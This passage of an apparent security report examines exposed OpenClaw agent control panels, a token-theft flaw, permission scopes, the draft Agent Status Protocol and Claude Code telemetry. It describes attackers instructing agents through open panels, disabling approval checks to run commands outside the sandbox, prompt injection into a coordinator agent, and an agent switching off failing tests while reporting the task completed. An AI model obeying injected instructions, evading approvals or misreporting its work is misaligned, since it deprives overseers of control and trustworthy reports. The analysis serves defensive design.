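The researcher began by viewing the dashboard, which displayed the configuration file with its credentials in plain text, according to PromptRiskDB, a threat catalogue that reproduces the steps of MITRE's case. Across several panels, the researcher found keys for Anthropic's models, tokens for Telegram bots, Slack credentials and addresses for linking a new device to a Signal account. Each of these gives access to a service outside OpenClaw, so the owner would have to replace them as well as close the panel.

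The researcher then typed instructions into the chat, and the agent carried them out as if they came from its owner. By invoking the agent's skills this way, the researcher gained root access, which permits any action, inside the agent's container. A container is a packaged environment that separates a program from the rest of the computer, so MITRE's summary shows full control of the agent and its container, but not of the whole machine.

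Visitors to an open panel could read the keys on the configuration page, or get the same keys by asking the agent to open the file and repeat them. Hiding the keys on the page would have blocked only the first route. The exposure model therefore has to include what a session can order an agent to fetch, as well as what the session can display.

MITRE's case describes a researcher's actions rather than a known theft. Xcitium reported that attackers were actively exploiting the weakness, but none of the published counts measures how many owners lost anything. "The January loss" below means what an outsider could have taken from an open panel.

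### Counting the panels

The published totals range from about 900 to more than 21,000, largely because people counted on different days during a week of very fast growth. AI CERTs, a secondary source, attributes the earliest figures to three parties. HackingPassion, a blog, reports by far the smallest number, eight, but counts only panels that were completely open.

| Who counted | When | Result | What they counted |
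|---|---|---|---|
| SOCRadar, according to AI CERTs | 25 January | About 900 | Exposed hosts |
| O'Reilly and Luis Catacora, using Shodan, according to AI CERTs | 25 January | About 1,009 | Dashboards with the panel's page title and no password prompt |
| Knostic, according to AI CERTs | 26 January | About 1,862 | Exposed instances |
| O'Reilly, according to HackingPassion | Late January | 8 | Panels completely open, without a login |
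| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Pages with either of the panel's two earlier titles |

Much of the confusion came from the word "exposed". Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* points out that people used it for several different conditions, the mildest being that a panel was reachable at a public address. An alert from the University of Hong Kong's ITS, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, called all of the 900 or more instances "unauthenticated", while Xcitium wrote that "many" of a similar total had no authentication. Censys found that most of the panels it could reach still required a token before a visitor could see or do anything.

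AI CERTs describes the 1,009 dashboards as having no password prompt, which seems to contradict Censys. The difference may arise because the panel's web page loads first, and the login takes place only when that page connects to the gateway. A scanner can therefore load the page and record its title without encountering a password prompt, even though the gateway would refuse a connection without a login.

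The number of open panels is unknown. O'Reilly's count of eight is a minimum and doesn't show what proportion were open. A search engine can list 1,800 panels in seconds, but checking whether one is open requires connecting to it. Censys's "most" is compatible with any number of open panels from zero to nearly 10,820. The evidence indicates that thousands of owners made their panels reachable and that at least a few gave strangers full access.

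The growth from about 1,000 panels to over 21,000 in less than a week mainly reflects how quickly people adopted the software. Censys searched for the Clawdbot and Moltbot titles, so its count would miss panels that already carried the OpenClaw name. Censys also cautions that it covers some hosting companies better than others. A figure of more than 30,000 also circulates, but it cannot be compared with these counts without its date and search terms.

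### A token theft that needed no exposed panel

A second flaw, listed as CVE-2026-25253 in the public register of software vulnerabilities, became public in the same week. Keeping the panel off the internet did not protect owners from it. MITRE treats it as a separate case from the exposed panels.

The official advisory, listed in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities as *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), describes how an attacker could steal a token. The panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened the page without checking it, then automatically connected to that address and sent the token stored in the browser. If a logged-in owner followed a malicious link, the attacker received a working token.

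With the token, the attacker could connect to the owner's real gateway, change its configuration and run code on the computer hosting it. This worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the attacker connected through the owner's browser, which could reach the gateway locally. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by making users confirm a new gateway address before the panel connects.

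Secondary accounts describe the flaw differently. Positive Technologies' *Openclaw · Openclaw · CVE-2026-25253* calls it an authentication bypass and says attackers could make the server send requests to internal systems. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026), which credits André Baptista and Mav Levin with the discovery, says the tokens leaked in the gateway's responses. The advisory says they leaked in the panel's outgoing connection, as does the one-sentence description in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026).

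The distinction affects what an owner should do. The gateway required a token and the attacker supplied a valid one, so a stronger token would not have helped. In a bypass, the gateway would have failed to require a token.

The theft also shows that an approval requirement gives little protection if the same login can remove it. MITRE notes that the attacker could turn off user confirmation in the configuration and then run commands directly on the host machine, outside the sandbox meant to contain the agent. An owner who had told the agent to ask before every command would then no longer be asked.

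### Masking the secrets

OpenClaw's developers soon stopped the panel from displaying the keys. According to the code change, OpenClaw's *security: redact credentials from config.get gateway responses*, a request to read the configuration had returned every credential in plain text, including the gateway's own login token. Any connected client could make that request, even a panel that had not logged in if the owner had turned off the device check, using a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". The project's changelog, *docs(changelog): curate 2026.2.6*, lists the change under a release from early February.

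The gateway redacts the configuration by field name, replacing the value of any field whose name contains "token", "password", "secret" or "API key" with a fixed marker. It also searches the raw text of the file for the same values. When an administrator saves edited settings, the gateway replaces the marker with the original secret, so the administrator can change a port number without seeing or destroying a password.

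A list of field names to mask misses secrets stored under other names. Web addresses can contain a user name and password, but a test added with the February change required a field called "baseUrl" to be left unmasked. OSV's *CVE-2026-35644* (2026) reports that, as a result, anyone with OpenClaw's read permission could obtain credentials embedded in such address fields for messaging channels before version 2026.3.22.

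Another leak lasted until version 2026.4.14. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-43528 Detail* (2026), the gateway masked the configuration but also returned copies of it under two other names, with the secrets intact. Clients with permission to read the configuration could therefore get model keys and the gateway's login material. The login material matters most, because a client that was only allowed to read could use it to gain permission to act. Neither flaw would have arisen if the response had included only fields from a list known to be harmless, though developers would then have to extend the list whenever they added a setting.

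By autumn 2026, the panel protected some secrets more than others. OpenClaw's *Feature and RPC reference* describes a store whose secret values the gateway never returns once saved. Environment values in the same store remain visible, so a key saved as an environment value by mistake would appear on the screen. Elsewhere in the configuration, the panel masks secrets by default, but administrators can reveal saved values in certain plugin credential fields, one field at a time.

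These rules cover the configuration, but a key can also appear in the panel through the agent's work. The chat view shows each shell command, and a viewer can expand it to see the arguments and raw output. OpenClaw masks credentials in error message details, but if an agent prints a settings file during an ordinary task, masking by configuration field does not apply to the output.

### What the read scope reveals

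OpenClaw now divides the rights of a connection into scopes. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists ten, of which these seven matter most for supervision:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| operator.read | Reading status, lists, logs, sessions and audit records |
| operator.sessions.read | Reading visible sessions and their history, without general access to the gateway |
| operator.sessions.write | The same, plus starting and continuing one's own sessions |
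| operator.write | Sending messages and invoking tools, plus everything in operator.read |
| operator.approvals | Deciding on requests to run commands or use plugins |
| operator.pairing | Managing which devices may connect |
| operator.admin | Everything, including configuration changes and high-risk approvals |

The read scope lets its holder read session history, including what the agent and its users wrote to each other, and follow the gateway's log files, but not send the agent instructions. OpenClaw added the two narrower session scopes later. An earlier edition of its *Operator scopes* lists only six scopes, with nothing between full read access and no read access. The newer operator.sessions.read hides general diagnostics but still exposes the conversations, which are more sensitive for most owners.

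None of the ten scopes grants access to an agent's state alone. Suppose the company with the booking website used OpenClaw and wanted a supervisor to see only when an agent was waiting for approval. The narrowest scope it could grant is operator.sessions.read, which would also show the supervisor the conversation in which the agent logged in to the database. The supervisor would also need operator.approvals to answer the request.

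Someone who stole the supervisor's session could read far back in the chat history. The panel requests up to 80 recent messages when a user opens a chat, and up to 1,000 more each time the user scrolls back. These page sizes were chosen to keep the screen fast and do not limit how much a session can read in total.

An administrator can limit what each user sees by assigning a named role that hides other people's sessions, shows them, or lets the user take part in them. The setting that hides sessions also denies access to the gateway's total spending, because the total could include hidden sessions. This is careful least-disclosure design, since a jump in spending can reveal that a colleague's agent is busy. The setting that shows sessions reveals complete shared transcripts from every agent, including tool output, and OpenClaw advises people to keep sensitive work in draft sessions. Some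 audit records stay visible to everyone with operator.read, whatever their role.

OpenClaw's developers have also had to repair the checks that enforce these scopes. OSV's *CVE-2026-35657* (2026) records that, before version 2026.3.25, one route to session history did not check for the read scope. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) describes a fault that gave write access to some plugin requests that had declared only read access, and rates it 2.0 out of 10 for severity.

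### Pairing devices and widening their rights

A scope limits what a connection may do, while device pairing controls which browsers and phones may connect. A new device must first log in to the gateway and then send a pairing request. Once someone approves the request, the device receives its own token with the approved scopes. An administrator can revoke a lost phone's token without changing everyone else's login, which avoids the problem Errico and colleagues found with shared tokens.

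A paired device needs new approval to gain more rights. If a browser approved for reading requests write access, the gateway creates a new request and waits. The approver must already hold every scope the device requests, so someone who can manage pairing but cannot write cannot approve write access, and only an administrator can approve administrator access. On a paired device, a user without administrator rights can see and manage only that device's own entry.

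One deliberate shortcut lets someone working directly on the gateway's computer issue a short-lived, single-use pass that gives one browser administrator rights. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Control UI* also describes automatic approval for browsers that connect directly from the same machine. This second shortcut depends on telling a direct local connection from one that a proxy has forwarded, the distinction that failed in January.

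Shared logins further weaken the protection that scopes provide. On several of the gateway's web interfaces, including the one for reading session history, anyone who presents the shared token or password receives the full default set of operator scopes, even if they request fewer. A company that gives the shared token to a read-only monitoring script therefore gives it much more than read access. The scopes are useful only if each person or device has a separate identity.

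An owner can start the gateway in a read-only mode, which lets people view the configuration through the panel but blocks changes through the gateway. Changes then have to be made outside it, for instance by editing the configuration file on the server. Someone with a stolen login therefore cannot loosen the approval rules through the gateway. An agent with enough access to the computer could still edit the file directly, so the owner would also need to restrict that access.

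### One trusted domain

OpenClaw describes the scopes as a guardrail within one trusted group of operators, "not hostile multi-tenant isolation". OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* explains that roles organise work among people who already trust each other. Organisations whose users might attack one another should run separate gateways, under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. An experimental tool sets up one container per customer, each with its own credentials and network.

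This limit is sensible for software that began as an assistant for one person. But someone who steals a session gets a trusted operator's identity without deserving that trust, so a company that relies on scopes to contain the thief expects more protection than the developers promise. The scopes still help, because the gateway checks them on every request, but the repairs made in the spring suggest that they should be treated as a second barrier. If the company in the example keeps its finance agent on a separate gateway, someone who steals the deployment supervisor's session cannot use an error in the scope checks to reach the finance agent's history.

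### What the changes would have prevented

| Change | What it would have prevented in January | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| A login for local connections too | Everything on panels that mistook outsiders for local users | Theft of a valid token through a malicious link |
| Confirmation of a new gateway address | The token theft, if the user refused | Every loss through open panels |
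| Device pairing | Entry from an unknown browser, even with a stolen token | Entry where the gateway approved proxied visitors automatically, or where the owner had switched the check off |
| Masked secrets | Reading keys on the configuration page | Message history, and keys the agent would repeat on request |
| Separate scopes | Commands from a visitor with only read access | Message history and logs, and everything if the visitor had the owner's full rights |
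| Read-only configuration | Removal of the approval rules through the gateway | Reading, and any command the existing rules allowed |

The login change would have made the largest difference, though it has little to do with what the panel displays. It would have kept strangers out of the panels that trusted the proxy. Pairing would have been a good second barrier for those panels, but only if the gateway had identified the visitors as non-local.

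The exposed keys were the most alarming part of the incident, but masking them would only have delayed an intruder slightly, since the intruder could have asked the agent for them. Masking combined with a session that could not send commands would have protected the keys much better, because the intruder could neither read them on the page nor ask for them. Scopes make that combination possible, but they do not help the many owners who use one login with full rights.

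The later design protects private messages the least. They were a large part of what O'Reilly found, but masking does not hide them, and even the narrowest permission for watching an agent gives access to the history of the sessions it covers. A company that wants its supervisors to know that an agent is waiting, without letting them or a thief read the agent's conversations, would need a feed that carries only the agent's state.

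## The Agent Status Protocol: reporting state without content

Gosmar, Dahl and colleagues (2026) propose a feed of this kind in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*. Version 0.1, published on 16 October 2026, is a working draft that invites comments and alternative designs. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to pass work to each other, already defines terms for the state of a task, and ordinary health checks already show whether a program responds. ASP combines signals like these into one live view of many agents.

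### From the agent to the dashboard

An agent reports by sending short messages called events to a status server. The server keeps the current state of every agent and passes it on to observers. Most observers are dashboards that a person watches, but alarm systems and other agents can also read the feed. An observer fetches a snapshot of all the agents, then keeps a connection open to receive each change as it happens.

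The agent starts every connection to the status server, with one optional exception, so its own computer doesn't have to accept connections from outside. Many OpenClaw owners had put the whole control panel on the internet. With ASP, an owner who only wanted to see whether the agent was working could have exposed just the status server, which stores no conversations and can't give the agent instructions.

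If an agent's software does not support ASP, a separate program called an adapter can report for it, using only what the adapter can observe. An adapter that follows a conversation among agents can detect which agent is speaking, but not whether a silent agent is waiting for its model, waiting for another agent or stuck. Gosmar and colleagues say adapters should leave such states blank rather than guess.

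### The five dimensions

A single status light would have to combine facts that vary independently. An agent can be online, slower than usual, halfway through a task and waiting for its turn to speak, all at once. ASP therefore describes state along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it tells the supervisor | Sample values |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and can take on work | idle, busy, at-capacity, paused, unreachable, crashed |
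| Health | Whether it is working properly | healthy, degraded, rate-limited, auth-error, stalled |
| Task | How far one particular task has got | queued, working, awaiting-approval, completed, failed |
| Floor | Whether it has the turn to speak in a conversation | requesting-floor, has-floor, floor-revoked |
| Governance | Whether anyone has restricted it | normal, sandboxed, under-review, quarantined |

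As in a parliamentary debate, the agent that has the "floor" may speak. When several agents discuss a question, one acts as convener and decides whose turn it is. In the paper's running example, an agent named Planner asks for the floor and receives it six seconds later. The dashboard shows that Planner is speaking, but not what it says.

When the agent that deploys version 2.4 of the booking website stops to ask about the customer database, its lifecycle is "busy", its health is "healthy", its task is "awaiting-approval" and its governance is "normal". It has no floor state because it isn't taking part in a conversation. Gosmar and colleagues took most of the task states from A2A but added "awaiting-approval" themselves. It may be the most useful value in the vocabulary for a supervisor who only needs to know when to act.

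### The rule against content

Events must not carry prompts, model outputs, user data or secrets. If a change of state needs explaining, the sender can add a reason, which should begin with a short code and may include a brief neutral description after it. In the paper's example, a research assistant stops work, gives the code "clarification-needed" and adds that it needs to know which time period to cover. The operator can see why the task stopped without opening the agent's log.

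If every sender obeys the rule, the theft of an observer's session falls under the state-only case of the exposure model, where the theft cannot spread. The feed's connection is read-only, so A₀ is also empty.

This protection adds a step when the supervisor has to make a decision. The feed shows that the deployment agent is waiting, but it contains neither the proposed database change nor a way to respond, so the supervisor has to open another interface for both. Separating the two has some value because the company could leave the status page open all day and require a fresh login for approvals. But the approval page now holds the sensitive evidence and needs its own protection.

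### An agent falls silent

An agent that has crashed cannot report the crash, so the status server has to infer it from silence. Each agent declares when it registers how often it will send a heartbeat, a small message that shows it is still running. The interval can be from 1 to 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing for two and a half intervals, it must mark the agent as unreachable and notify the observers. This allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay.

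In the paper's worked example, an agent named Web Browser has declared a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds. Its last event arrives at 17:01:39. The next two heartbeats do not arrive, and at 17:02:04, after 25 seconds of silence, the server changes the agent's lifecycle from "busy" to "unreachable". The server generates this event itself and sends it to the dashboard.

Web Browser's last known task stays on the screen so that a supervisor can see what the failure interrupted. A label marks the task as stale, because the supervisor might otherwise think the agent was still working on it. The next event from Web Browser clears the "unreachable" state. If none comes, the server may eventually treat the agent as offline and discard its live state. Gosmar and colleagues recommend waiting 24 hours before doing so.

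An agent reported as "unreachable" may have crashed or lost its connection, or it may still be working while its reporting has failed. To narrow down the cause, the server may send one request to an address that the agent supplied when it registered. The server contacts an agent only in this case. A reply suggests that the reporting has failed.

An unreachable agent may still be copying files to a server. The status change shows the overseer that contact is lost but does not affect the agent. A company that wants its agents to pause when they lose contact, as industrial equipment can, has to build that into the agents. It should also avoid long heartbeat intervals, since an agent with the maximum interval of 300 seconds could be silent for twelve and a half minutes before anyone received a warning.

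### Telling slow from stuck

A heartbeat shows that part of the agent is still running, but the main work may have stopped. Many programs send heartbeats from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main work and can keep reporting "healthy" indefinitely if that work freezes.

ASP uses a progress counter to detect stalled agents. The agent increases the counter each time it completes a step, such as a call to its model or to a tool, and includes the current value in every heartbeat. It also declares how long the counter may go without increasing. If the agent has a task in the "working" or "retrying" state and the counter doesn't increase within that time, the server changes the agent's health to "stalled". The server clears this status when it receives a higher value. Tasks waiting for a person or another agent don't trigger the change, so the deployment agent would not appear stalled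 just because nobody had answered its request.

If the booking website's tests take eight minutes and the agent runs them with a single tool call, the counter does not change during that time, so a five-minute limit would produce a false alarm on every deployment. Gosmar and colleagues advise setting the limit separately for each agent and, where useful, each type of task. An optional activity code in the heartbeat, such as "tool-call" or "waiting-input", also helps a supervisor interpret a long pause.

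Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the main work loop, so that a frozen loop also stops the heartbeat. The programmer then has to keep the loop running while a call is in progress. If the loop waited for each reply, an agent with a 10-second heartbeat interval would appear unreachable during a one-minute call to the model.

The counter measures activity rather than useful work. An agent that repeats the same failing command completes a step each time, so its counter keeps rising. A compromised agent can report any number. The mechanism is also optional, and the server cannot detect a stall in an agent that sends only plain heartbeats.

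### When reports disagree

Other components often notice a failure before the agent reports it, or notice something the agent would not report. ASP lets them send events about the agent under their own credentials. How much such an event counts depends on the dimension:

| Dimension | Who can contradict the agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | The status server, or the program that runs the agent's process | "Unreachable" or "crashed" replaces the agent's report until the agent sends a new event |
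| Health | The status server | "Stalled" replaces the agent's report until the progress counter rises |
| Health | Peers, meaning other agents that work with it | The observation appears beside the agent's own report |
| Task | The status server | "Timed-out" can replace an unfinished state after a declared maximum duration |
| Governance | A guardrail or an operator | The restriction stands until someone with equal or higher authority lifts it |

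A guardrail is software that screens what an agent does or produces. In the example, a guardrail detects a possible prompt injection against an agent named Summary Writer and sets the agent's governance state to "quarantined". Summary Writer cannot clear the quarantine by reporting that everything is normal. Operators rank above guardrails, and guardrails rank above the agent, so an operator can clear the quarantine, and a guardrail cannot undo an operator's decision.

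Peers have less power. Suppose Planner calls the research assistant three times and gets no answer. Planner can report each timeout, and the server must show these reports next to the assistant's own claim to be healthy. Dashboards should highlight the disagreement. The server doesn't decide which agent is right, which is sensible because the fault might lie in Planner's own connection, or Planner might be compromised. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several peers that agree should be able to change another agent's health state.

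The ranking has a weakness at the top because ASP gives operator authority to software acting for people, as well as to people themselves. One example is a "Coordinator Agent" that reads alerts from guardrails and decides which agents to isolate. Under the rule of equal authority, this agent could lift a human operator's quarantine. An attacker who deceived the coordinator would then control the governance state of every agent. A company could prevent this by ranking people above software, but version 0.1 has no separate level for people.

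An operator who quarantines a compromised agent may also revoke its reporting credential. The server then rejects the agent's events, and the agent becomes unreachable after two and a half silent intervals, as any other agent would. Investigators can still see its last known state, marked as stale. Peers and guardrails can still report on the agent because they use their own credentials.

Revoking that credential stops the agent's reports but not its actions. If the compromised agent holds the deployment key, it can still install software on three servers, and the company has to revoke the key separately. ASP also only publishes the quarantine decision, and other programs have to enforce it. The convener can take away the agent's floor, and the software that distributes work can stop sending it tasks.

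### What state gives away

Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that state is useful to an attacker, because it reveals which systems exist, what they are doing and when they fail. An agent's registration may include its name, version and capabilities, so someone who steals the feed gets a list of the company's agents. The "auth-error" state means that an agent's credentials have expired or are invalid, and knowing this would help an attacker write its operator a convincing phishing email about renewing them.

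Guardrails that run as agents also report their own state, so that operators notice when one stops working. If the guardrail that screens Summary Writer becomes unreachable, the thief can also see this in the feed and know that it is a good time to attack Summary Writer. Gosmar and colleagues recommend restricting the affected agents until the guardrail returns, which would help if the restriction took effect before the attack began.

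Patterns over time can also reveal what kind of work agents are doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested this on the encrypted network traffic of teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. They trained a classifier on labelled examples to identify the kind of task without reading any messages. It was right 54 to 59 per cent of the time using the timing and rhythm of the traffic without message sizes, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Including sizes raised accuracy to about 86 per cent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) had already reported that timing and volume were enough to tell different agent behaviours apart.

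Neither study tested ASP, and status events differ from network packets in ways that could make inference harder or easier. A heartbeat every ten seconds gives much coarser timing than a packet capture, but a status feed directly reports when an agent starts a task, calls a tool or delegates work, which a network eavesdropper has to infer. The classifier's job was also easier than a real attacker's might be, because every task belonged to one of the ten kinds it was trained on. When the agents coordinated differently from those in its training examples, its accuracy fell to 52 per cent even with sizes included.

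Plain numbers can identify people. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, ran agent workflows on invented customers' records and exported the traces with different amounts of detail. One export contained only metadata, such as counts, error types and settings. The researchers searched it for names, email addresses and other identifiers, including encoded ones, and could not identify the requested customer in any of 240 runs. But an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of those runs from the number of rows the agent processed.

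ASP's recommended measurements include the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), the cost and the number of active tasks, but not row counts. A customer with an unusually large file might stand out in the token counts in the same way, though nobody has tested this. Xu and colleagues stopped the attack on another of their exports by removing selected counters, and their diagnostic program could still repair every fault. A company using ASP could similarly leave token counts out of the supervisor's feed and send them to the people who manage costs.

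### How content can return

The rule against content depends on the sender following it. A status server can check an event's format, but a format check can't establish whether the text given as a reason is neutral. If the deployment agent cannot reach the database, it might report "dependency-down" followed by the error message. That message can include the database password, which would then appear on every dashboard that shows the agent.

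The draft recommends a maximum event size of 16 kilobytes, enough for more than 2,000 words of English. A much lower limit on reasons would reduce the damage from a careless agent. Accepting only codes from a fixed list would be safer still, but it would rule out explanations such as the research assistant's question about the time period. Gosmar and colleagues are considering a shared list of governance codes so that operators can compare alerts from different products. That list would also reduce the need for free text.

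Identifiers can also leak content. ASP gives every task an ID, and software that builds the ID from a file name could produce something like the "layoff_bob" example in SlotGuard. Random IDs avoid this. Agent names need similar care because anyone who sees that an agent called "Acquisition Due Diligence" is online learns of the plan.

Vendors can add their own fields in a section of the event named "ext", and servers must preserve and forward any that they do not recognise. This lets a company add a new guardrail without updating its server. In the paper's example, a guardrail uses the section to give its identity and its confidence in an alert, 0.92. But a server that drops unfamiliar fields as a precaution does not conform to the draft. If a vendor put a fragment of the suspicious prompt in "ext", it would break the rule against content, and the server would still forward the fragment to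 everyone.

Free text is also risky because the Coordinator Agent reads the same stream as the dashboard. A compromised agent can write anything in its reason field, including an instruction to the coordinator, which would be an indirect prompt injection of the kind Brömme describes. The coordinator would be much harder to manipulate this way if it received only codes and numbers.

ASP can also optionally accept traces from OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. A company that already collects these traces can send them to the status server, which converts them into events. The start of an agent's run becomes "working", and its end becomes "completed" or "failed". OpenTelemetry traces can include prompts and outputs if the operator has chosen to record them. Observers would still see only the agent's state, but an attacker who controlled the server could read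 the prompts and outputs sent to it.

The draft specifies which parts of a trace to convert but gives no rule for discarding the rest. An adapter running beside the agent could convert those parts and send only the resulting events. The status server would then never receive the content, and the company would not have to trust it to delete anything.

### What "completed" is worth

"Completed" means that a task finished successfully, and the agent itself normally reports this. In the deployment where the agent switched off two failing tests, ASP would show a healthy agent, a rising progress counter and a completed task, all consistent with a sound release. The unchecked to-do items that Khan and K S counted suggest that this weakness is common.

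Agents' logs have a similar limit. Bühler (2026), in *AgentSpy*, describes an agent's own record as evidence "only as far as the agent is cooperative", and proposes observing the agent's actions at the operating-system level. ASP can carry such an observer's conclusions, but its rules give outside observations less influence over tasks than over governance. The server may mark an overdue task as timed out, but no rule lets a checker's finding override a false "completed".

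The draft also makes the error hard to correct, because "completed" is a final state and the server must reject any later change to it. If a reviewer discovers the two missing tests an hour after the deployment, nobody can change the task to "failed". The reviewer can place the agent under review, which affects the whole agent, or someone can open a new task. A separate verification field, with values such as "unchecked", "confirmed" and "disputed", would solve this without revealing any content.

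Some faults can be detected only by examining the content, or at least a comparison based on it. Xu and colleagues planted errors in their workflows and ran a diagnostic program to find them. With only metadata, the program found 115 of 120 structural faults, such as incomplete reads, but none of the 60 cases in which the agent had used the wrong customer's records or mixed records from several customers. ASP carries less information than their metadata did, so a supervisor with only the feed would probably find fewer faults.

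They solved this by having a trusted program make the comparison and export the result. It might report that none of the records belonged to the requested customer, without naming the customer. With these facts the diagnostic program found all 60 cases, and the search for identifiers still found nothing. In ASP, a checking program could send such a fact as a reason code. The code "test-count-mismatch" would have exposed the problem with the booking website. As with Oswal's approach, someone has to think of the comparison beforehand. Xu and colleagues also tried a second, independently written diagnostic program. It repaired 39 of 42 faults using the comparison facts, and all 42 using an export that kept the records but replaced customers' identities with consistent pseudonyms.

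### Who may watch, and what else they may do

Observers must be authorised to read the feed, but version 0.1 does not specify how to issue, limit, renew or revoke their credentials, so each company has to decide this for itself. ASP offers only state and has no scopes. OpenClaw has ten scopes, but none that grants access to state alone.

An observer can ask the server for events about only one agent or conversation. This filter removes irrelevant updates but does not restrict access. If the company gave the deployment supervisor a general observer's credential, anyone who stole it could omit the filter and watch the finance agent too. Observers that reconnect can also ask for the events they missed, and the draft sets no limit on how far back they may go. To apply least disclosure, the server would have to tie each credential to particular agents, dimensions and periods, and check every request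 against those limits.

Gosmar and colleagues list a standard set of credentials as an open question. They suggest separate scopes for reporting one's own state, reporting on other agents, and observing. This would prevent someone with a stolen dashboard login from quarantining agents, which is a danger as long as one component can both observe and report. But a single observing scope would still give access to the whole feed.

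Two other drafts from 2026 make different choices about access. Liang (2026), in *Agent Health State*, requires every agent to publish its basic health at a public web address that anyone can read without logging in. The information is meant to help a stranger's agent decide whether to use this one, so requiring a login would defeat the purpose. Liang reports that only 2,201 of 181,666 agents with public addresses gave a valid response. Liang also concedes that the measurements could help someone plan an attack, and that a personal assistant's daily pattern of activity could reveal its owner's habits. For personal assistants, the draft recommends publishing only "healthy" or "unhealthy", or requiring a login for the details. A company supervising its own agents knows who its observers are, so it has no reason to accept this exposure.

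*Simple Agent Management Protocol (SAMP)* (Efstathiou, 2026) combines monitoring and control in one protocol. A management system can query an agent's state, change its settings and have it run operations from an approved list. Execution is off by default, and an implementation can support the monitoring functions alone. But SAMP does not define different rights for different users, and it only advises against including prompts and secrets in replies unless they are required and authorised. A supervisor could respond to a problem faster than with ASP, but someone who stole the management system's credentials could also do more.

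Efstathiou is more careful than Gosmar and colleagues about evidence. In SAMP, a heartbeat proves only that the reporting software can respond, not that a task has progressed or finished. A message that passes on a verdict must identify both who reached the verdict and who sent the message. SAMP treats an unverified approval as undecided and never treats missing evidence as evidence of good behaviour. ASP records who reported each event, so it could adopt the same distinctions for completed tasks without carrying any more of their content.

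### An untested design

Gosmar and colleagues report no deployment or measurements, and their sample dashboard of twelve agents shows illustrative data. They describe a reference implementation and a set of conformance tests as possible next steps. The draft names a project repository as the common place for the specification and any software, so a company that wants to build on ASP can check there for a version later than 0.1.

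The proposed first trial of the Agent Status Protocol would run two or three agents in an existing test environment, with a delayed response, a timeout and a deliberate break in reporting, to check whether the reported states match what the agents are doing. Another proposed test would measure how quickly a guardrail's alert becomes visible to every observer. None of the proposed trials would measure how much an intruder could learn from the feed.

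## What the monitoring of Claude Code exposes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is already in wide use, so its monitoring can be examined in more detail than a draft protocol's. It reads and edits files and runs shell commands, usually on the developer's own computer. A company can collect telemetry, retrieve session transcripts through an interface for compliance staff, or let developers follow and steer sessions from a phone. These channels disclose very different amounts of information, and telemetry alone can range from a few counts to the entire conversation.

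### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Telemetry is data that a program sends out about its own operation. OpenTelemetry, the common standard, defines three main kinds of telemetry. Metrics are numbers over time, such as tokens used per hour. Log events record single occurrences, such as the end of a command. Traces link the steps of one request, and each step is called a span. The program sends this data to a collector, a server that the operator chooses, and dashboards and alarm systems get the data from the collector.

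OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field in these records a requirement level. A program that calls a model must report the type of operation and the provider, and should report the model's name and the number of tokens. Prompts, outputs, system instructions, and the arguments and results of tool calls are opt-in. If an operation fails, the program reports a class of error, such as "timeout". This avoids leaking a database password through the error message when a connection fails.

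The default is to record no content. Operators can also record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volumes are manageable and privacy rules either don't apply or are met, as in testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and recording only a reference to it on the span.

The separate store is a good example of least disclosure. A dashboard can show that a command ran and link to its text, while the store's permissions control who can open the link. Someone who steals the dashboard session gets the text only if that session also opens the store. But the conventions don't define a common format for the references. Under the conventions, the code that uploads content should also work independently of the opt-in settings, so an operator who turns off the recording of prompts could still be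 copying every prompt to the store.

These conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that they now have their own repository. The software company TrueFoundry describes the current event for detailed content as also opt-in, and says the standard leaves retention, access and redaction to the operator.

### Claude Code's telemetry switches

Claude Code follows the same principle. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it exports nothing through OpenTelemetry until someone turns telemetry on and chooses where to send it. Anthropic's operational telemetry is separate and has its own settings.

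Once the export is on, the default events describe activity without quoting it. They include the length of each prompt and response, the name of each built-in tool, whether a call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and output. The metrics count tokens, estimated cost, lines of code, commits and pull requests. If a developer has signed in with a Claude account, each event also includes an email address and account identifiers. Events from the desktop app can also include the paths of folders the developer selected, and a path can reveal a client's name or a confidential project.

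Five switches add content:

| Switch | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of prompts, and of responses unless the next switch says otherwise |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The text of Claude's responses |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Shell commands, tool arguments, full error messages, and the names of custom tools |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents and command output, on trace spans only |
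| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Complete requests to the model and its replies, including the conversation so far |

If a company turns on the first switch, which exports prompts, and leaves the response switch unset, it gets the responses too. The responses may be riskier, since Khan and K S found far more credential-like strings in agents' messages than in developers' prompts. A company that wants only prompts has to set the response switch to 0. Even then, an optional mode called detailed beta tracing exports the model's output on its spans.

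According to Anthropic, newer versions of Claude Code send the text of each prompt under two field names, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, because some databases lose the first. A filter at the collector that deletes only `prompt` therefore leaves a full copy in `prompt_text`. OpenClaw's masked configuration had much the same problem.

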